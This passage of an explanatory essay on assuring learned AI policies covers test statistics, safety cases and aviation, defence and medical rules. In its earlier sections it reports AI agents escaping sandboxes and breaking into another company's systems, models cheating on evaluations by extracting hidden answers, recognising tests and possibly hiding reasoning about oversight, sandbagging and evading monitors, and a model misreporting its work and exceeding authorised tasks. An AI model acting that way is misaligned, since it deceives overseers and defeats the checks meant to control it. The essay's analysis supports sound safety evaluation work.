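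Simple guards still help. A sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, can block internet access whatever the weights are, but engineers have to verify it as carefully as the robot's brakes. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got through a gap in its network restrictions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also uses monitors that read an agent's reasoning and commands, but these monitors are largely neural networks too, so they aren't simple and verified as the Simplex design requires.

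### Three time horizons for one model

Measuring what an agent can do has also become difficult. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

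| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can have this effect. Out of 20 tasks that each take a person 20 hours, a model solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the assessor excludes the eight tasks on which it cheated. The same behavior therefore gives an estimated horizon below, above or equal to 20 hours, respectively.

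All three treatments have a flaw. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating, and scoring it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

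METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its published account. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When the policy can recognise a test

The sampling bounds assume that test episodes are representative of deployment. The delivery robot's laser readings don't show whether a delivery is a test, but a language model's context often contains clues that it is being tested, such as an implausibly easy opportunity to cheat. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Reinforcement learning may encourage this, because a model can raise its score by working out what the grader rewards.

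OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces this through part of the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It uses alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The tests came from work that OpenAI published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. None of them were used in training. During one stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

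The rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly overall during that stage, so the growing awareness didn't make the model look safer. However, the joint work had found that such reasoning did affect how often the released o3 misbehaved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes similar signs in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a clean test record. Let p be the failure probability in use and d the share of tests that the policy recognises. If it never fails in a test it recognises, and fails at the usual rate in the others, then

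failure rate in tests = (1 − d) × p

At d = 0.99, 3,000 clean tests count as only 30, and the upper bound on p rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. At d = 0.206, they count as about 2,380, which would barely change the bound. But the 20.6% includes only the runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test. To calculate any bound on p, the assessor also needs an upper limit on how often the model recognises a test without writing it down. Tests can lose value as evidence in this way even if the policy has no intention to deceive, if its behaviour depends on clues that are common in tests and rare in use.

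Later training can remove written reasoning about grading or oversight while leaving its cause unclear. In one test, o3 had an opportunity to falsify a log. Between the end of the capabilities stage and release, the share of runs with such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. They are still working on ways to distinguish the two.

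The same doubt applies to newer models. Apollo found written awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade outlet Forkast. Apollo reported higher awareness for Astra. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

METR found Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring, because they showed that OpenAI could detect and report misbehaviour. METR might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it could have learned to evade detection. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a policy behaves well only when it recognises a test. If such a policy would pass the tests as reliably as a safe one, a pass leaves that chance at 10%. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access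 to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide.

### Release decisions based on tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was better aligned than Sol. Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra strayed from safety rules more often than Sol and GPT-5.5, according to an AFP report in Thanh Niên, *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. Both findings can be correct because the two sets of tests differ. An assessor would need to know which tests better resemble the intended use.

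On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but gives no numerical threshold for that bar.

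A failed test can be stronger evidence against releasing a model than a passed test is for releasing it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested, that could explain why it passed, but not why it failed. Tests of dangerous abilities are an exception, because a model looks safer when it does badly on them. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors.

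*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it announced the GPT-6.1 decision, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

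The guidelines would have a second team member write a dissent looking for holes in the argument. Each senior reviewer could then veto the run, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time (Bu, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 2026). Developers would also track whether models recognise tests, and would set thresholds that block further work (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). But the guidelines cover only training, so a completed case wouldn't by itself justify using the agent in a pharmacy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

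By 18 November, OpenAI was describing a wider process in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before passing agreed capability limits, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open both the threshold and how to pass the check.

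### Staged release and monitoring in place of guarantees

Supporters of staged release argue that developers can learn more from limited, closely watched use than from further tests. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

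The statistical argument for this approach is good. The assessor wants to sample real tasks, and these contain fewer clues that reveal a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal Codex traffic. A popular agent also accumulates evidence quickly. At a million tasks a day, an agent would take three days to complete the 3 million clean tasks needed to support a limit of 1 in 1 million for similar users and tasks.

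Monitoring can also limit the damage when something goes wrong. In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into another company's systems. When OpenAI later replayed the record through its improved monitors, they raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, Business Today reports. In the September incident, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and it now has a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

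The replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers already knew about the incident when they improved the monitors. The September alert is a fairer test, but it is a single case. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage. If a model behaves well only when its context suggests somebody is watching, its failures will also cluster where monitoring is missing or hard to notice, and a clean record from monitored use would be weak evidence of how it behaves there.

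Frequent updates shorten the record as well. OpenAI had planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month.

Staged release is a reasonable substitute for a guarantee when a failure is visible, limited and reversible. If the pharmacy agent orders the wrong quantity, a pharmacist can notice and cancel the order, and the hospital can expand the agent's role as its record improves. If the agent emails patient records to a stranger, an alert a minute later can't undo the disclosure. For that action, the hospital needs a block that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, or a person who approves each message before it goes out.

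## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The hospital's assessor may now have a specification, a log of clean test runs, a list of counterexamples, several proofs and a verified guard. The assessor can't simply add these up, because a proof about braking and a count of deliveries support different claims. Engineers usually combine such evidence in a structured argument called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety.

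### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot fails in at most 1 in 10,000 deliveries in this hospital". Suppose the evidence for it is 30,000 simulated deliveries without a failure. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. Here it requires that the runs were independent, that conditions occur as often in the simulation as in the hospital, and that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the robot fail.

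A doubt is a reason the claim might be false even though the evidence is correct. The glass doors, for example, cast doubt on the simulator. The assessor can respond by testing the robot at real glass doors, or by narrowing the claim to wards without them. If neither is possible, the hospital has to decide whether to accept the risk, and the case should record who made that decision.

A short case for the delivery robot might contain these claims:

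| Claim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The formula captures what the hospital means by a safe delivery | incident records, and trajectories that nurses have judged | a hazard that nobody has mentioned |
| The robot in use matches the one tested | checks on the weights, the action rule and the sensor software | the next monthly update |
| The guard stops the robot before it touches anything its sensors detect | a proof about braking, and brake tests on wet floors with a full load | worn brakes that fall outside the model |
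| Obstacles that the sensors miss rarely lead to contact | staged tests with glass, cables and feet | objects that nobody thought to stage |
| The robot finishes its deliveries with the guard on | counted runs in the simulator and the hospital | visiting hours busier than those tested |

Searches for failures don't appear in the evidence column because they are mainly used to test the claims. A search that finds nothing only reduces one particular doubt, such as whether the system might collide with something in a narrow doorway.

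The failure rates in the claims also have to add up to no more than the hospital's limit. Suppose the assessor allows 1 failure in 20,000 deliveries for obstacles that the sensors miss, 1 in 40,000 for failures of the guard and 1 in 40,000 for unfinished deliveries, for a total of 1 in 10,000. Showing all three by counting, with 95% confidence overall, would take about 164,000 deliveries without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the total alone. Splitting the limit only saves work if a proof or a set of staged tests can replace some of the counting.

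Doubts about the argument itself can outweigh everything else. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the braking model is right, and thinks that if it is wrong, the robot will hit somebody once in 100 deliveries. The chance of a collision on the next delivery is then at least 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. That alone reaches the hospital's limit, however rigorous the proof is.

### A method for policies that learn by trial and error

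Researchers at the University of York wrote a widely cited method for building such cases, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It suits supervised learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL. It keeps the six stages of the original, each of which produces one part of the argument:

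1. **Safety scoping.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. This stage is unchanged.
2. **Safety requirements.** For an object detector, the team would translate these into acceptable rates of missed objects and false alarms. A policy's requirements largely repeat the system's, because the team has to judge sequences of actions.
3. **Data management.** A policy generates its own data by acting, so the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of assembling datasets. The usual checks on data (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) now apply to the simulator.
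4. **Model learning.** The developers train one or more policies, record the reward function and choose the best candidate using the internal tests.
5. **Verification.** An independent team tests the chosen policy against a plan that the developers haven't seen. It concentrates on dangerous situations and looks for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted.
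6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy inside the whole system. Its log of errors has to cover sequences of states, because the decisive mistake may come many steps before the crash.

If a policy fails at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one. The method therefore assumes that the assessor can influence development from the start. An assessor who receives a finished policy can still carry out the scoping, requirements, verification and deployment stages, but has to rely on the supplier's records for the other two. Imrie and colleagues mention a 2024 safety case that applied three stages of the original method to a small autonomous car whose RL component already existed.

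### What the worked example leaves unproved

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range readings. The vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out at 250 steps, while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 tests. The verification team then ran 500 random tests and 250 that started close to the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model and analysed it with a program called PRISM.

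| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random tests | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle, and they recommend returning to the data management stage. The independent team found this weakness in a policy that had passed its developers' tests, which is good evidence for keeping the verification plan secret.

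These results don't show that the vehicle meets its requirements in general. Even if the 60.4% were a direct count from 5,000 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 59.3% at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate that close to the 60% limit would take around 40,000 trials. The 57.6% is also weak evidence of a problem, because a vehicle with a true rate of 60% would score 57.6% or lower in about a quarter of such tests.

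The result for unsafe zones is even less informative, because the requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in those zones, but the tests report only an average. If a quarter of missions spent 50 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent four, the average would be 15.5, even though one mission in four broke the limit. An average above 20, like the one for starts near the obstacle, proves that at least one mission broke it.

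The published formulas also contain mistakes. As printed, the reward function subtracts a negative penalty, so it would give the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The formal check swaps the labels for "collided" and "reached the goal", which would require collisions in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the software used the right versions, but an assessor has to compare the formulas with the requirements line by line, because a well-organised case can still contain errors like these.

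The example assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so it doesn't test the hardest premise in the hospital's case. The policy also never reached the deployment stage. Imrie and colleagues plan a larger demonstration with a physical robot. Their method specifies what evidence an assessor should collect and in what order, but the amount needed still depends on the limit somebody sets.

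### Aviation rules that leave out reinforcement learning

Aviation regulators are writing detailed rules for learned systems, but the main drafts don't yet cover reinforcement learning. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a proposal that covers supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA intends to extend it later to reinforcement learning and generative AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

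EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules that the agency may amend, from aircraft design to air traffic control. The first proposal in the 2026 series, published in April, concerned aerodromes instead, according to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*.

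Engineers are drafting a joint standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE International calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) described the standard's scope to the FAA in August 2025. The first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and don't change in use, so the standard won't cover reinforcement learning until a second issue. The first issue also stops at design assurance level C, which corresponds to failures with "major" effects, so developers can't use it for functions that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B.

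The committee had hoped to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Also listed there is a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target of 30 June 2027. That report would identify the gaps, so guidance developers could follow would come later.

A developer can't apply the rules for supervised learning to a policy unchanged. In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to test a model on independent data that reflect its operating conditions, and to put a numerical bound on how well it will perform on new inputs. A fixed set of photographs can serve this purpose for an image classifier, but a fixed dataset can't do so for a policy, because the policy's actions partly determine which states it encounters.

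EASA and the FAA also disagree about which evidence matters most. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two regulators' approaches from the aircraft industry's viewpoint. They describe EASA's approach as "standards-first", with many objectives for how developers manage data and training. The FAA worries that the draft standard emphasises the development process too much and the deployed model too little. The agency wants evidence about the model's expected error, sensitivity to small changes in input and behaviour outside the approved conditions.

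This difference matters when an assessor receives a frozen policy without a full training history. The assessor could gather much of the evidence the FAA asks for by examining the policy, but could not reconstruct the records EASA asks for. Process evidence such as these records exists partly because testing the finished product can't demonstrate the strictest failure rates, so an assessor should want both kinds of evidence.

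Even for supervised learning, nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that NASA researchers consider necessary for learned aircraft components. It does not cover reinforcement learning, and it leaves for later the question of what evidence would be sufficient for a given level of risk.

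### Defence, roads, medicine and the EU AI Act

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically and independently, whether their decisions come from machine learning or complex programmed rules, so it includes policies trained by reinforcement learning. The department recommends assurance cases, adversarial testing, run-time guards and continued testing after it accepts a system. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete or untestable, and that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers. An assessor can ask for the recommended methods, but the guidebook is not a directive and does not oblige anyone to use them.

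Rules for road vehicles mostly describe the required behaviour and leave the training method open. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane keeping system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An assessor therefore needs a standard for what was preventable. Testers face the same difficulty when they use search tools to check whether a better policy could have avoided a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim either for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers or for better road safety overall.

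Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for specified future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. A company could then replace one frozen treatment policy with another without a new application, provided the change stays within the plan. The assessor therefore has to judge the tests that each later version must pass, as well as the current version.

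The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It doesn't set a failure rate for a learned controller. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that lawmakers had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. EASA is turning the Act's requirements into its own detailed specifications for aviation.

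### What the published research agendas ask for

The FAA's research plans include a catalogue of the unexpected behaviours that learned systems produce, as well as studies of formal methods, black-box testing and run-time guards. The FAA asks why a guard's backup isn't the main controller if it can guarantee safety, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee. The delivery robot's backup can't be its main controller because it only applies the brakes, and the robot has to deliver medicines.

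The FAA and NASA are also exploring a form of assurance case based on three "overarching properties":

- **Intent** means that the stated requirements match what people want. The formula for the delivery robot would lack it if nobody had thought of fire doors.
- **Correctness** means that the system does what the requirements state.
- **Innocuity** means that anything the system does beyond its requirements causes no unacceptable harm. A learned habit of heading for the end of every corridor might violate it.

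The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. This fits the evidence on misgeneralised goals.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) identifies ten research gaps. Like the FAA, the committee wants better formal verification and better tests of complete systems. It reports that current verifiers fall orders of magnitude short of handling the best perception models, and that researchers have barely begun to develop methods for evaluating whole systems in use. It puts more weight than the FAA on changing how models learn, for example by preventing them from relying on accidental correlations and by making their uncertainty estimates accurate.

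The committee also proposes public benchmarks, including some for reinforcement learning, that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. A system would have to keep its risk below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies. A delivery robot would fail, for example, if it met the limit only when few of its deliveries fell in visiting hours. EUROCAE's planned report on reinforcement learning has a narrower purpose, which is to compare the technique with a single standard.

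### How safe a policy has to be

Even with better methods, regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Supporters of fixed failure-rate limits argue that the limit should depend on the possible harm, whatever technology causes it, because passengers have the same interest in surviving whether a neural network or a hydraulic pump fails. Fixed limits also let engineers add up risks. In aviation, the limit of 1 in 1 billion per hour for each catastrophic failure comes from a target of no more than one accident in 10 million hours, divided among an assumed total of roughly 100 potential catastrophic failures. A learned controller allowed to fail at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour would use up the allowance for the whole airliner.

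The National Academies illustrate how far learned components are from such limits by comparing an error rate of 1 in 1 billion with an image classifier that is right 97% of the time. The gap is less precise than these figures suggest, because mislabeling one image is not the same as a system failure. Still, the committee reasonably concludes that engineers will have to add safeguards around the learned component to reach strict error rates.

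The best argument for parity with human operators is that rejecting a system leaves the job to people, who can cause more injuries than the system would. Suppose the delivery robot bumps into somebody once in 3,000 deliveries, while porters with trolleys do so once in 2,000 trips. If the hospital rejects the robot for exceeding its limit of 1 in 10,000 and keeps the porters, then at 1,000 deliveries a day it should expect about 183 bumps a year instead of 122.

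Critics of parity with humans reply that equal averages can hide different harms. A heavy robot may injure people more seriously than a trolley does, and may hit mostly patients who can't step aside. Every robot in the fleet also shares the same weights, so a new type of door could make them all fail at once, whereas porters would make different mistakes. The choice of human baseline matters too, because the average for drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. Parity is a sensible minimum for the hospital if it compares injuries of equal severity, on the same routes and for the same groups of people. It is much less useful for equipment that already meets a stricter limit than any human could.

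Supporters of gradual approval point out that nobody yet knows which evidence best predicts safe behaviour. The FAA's plan to start with minor functions would let developers and regulators learn this where failures do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, which covers minor failures, and the FAA agreed with the company on how to show compliance. Similarly, EASA will not initially accept learned components at the two highest levels, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes its support for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

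The weakness of this approach is that success with minor functions may reveal little about critical ones. The Collins network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can check its output against that algorithm, and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice. A policy that learned to steer by trial and error usually has neither a reference algorithm nor a pilot reviewing its decisions. A year of good altitude recommendations would show that regulators can process the paperwork for a neural network, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether such a policy is safe.

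Gradual approval provides better evidence when the function stays the same and only the possible harm changes. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for some systems on small drones even if their failure could lead to a loss of control. A learned steering policy could therefore build up a record on these drones, which carry nobody. Each move to a larger aircraft or a busier area would still need a stated limit on failures and evidence that the earlier record applies under the new conditions.
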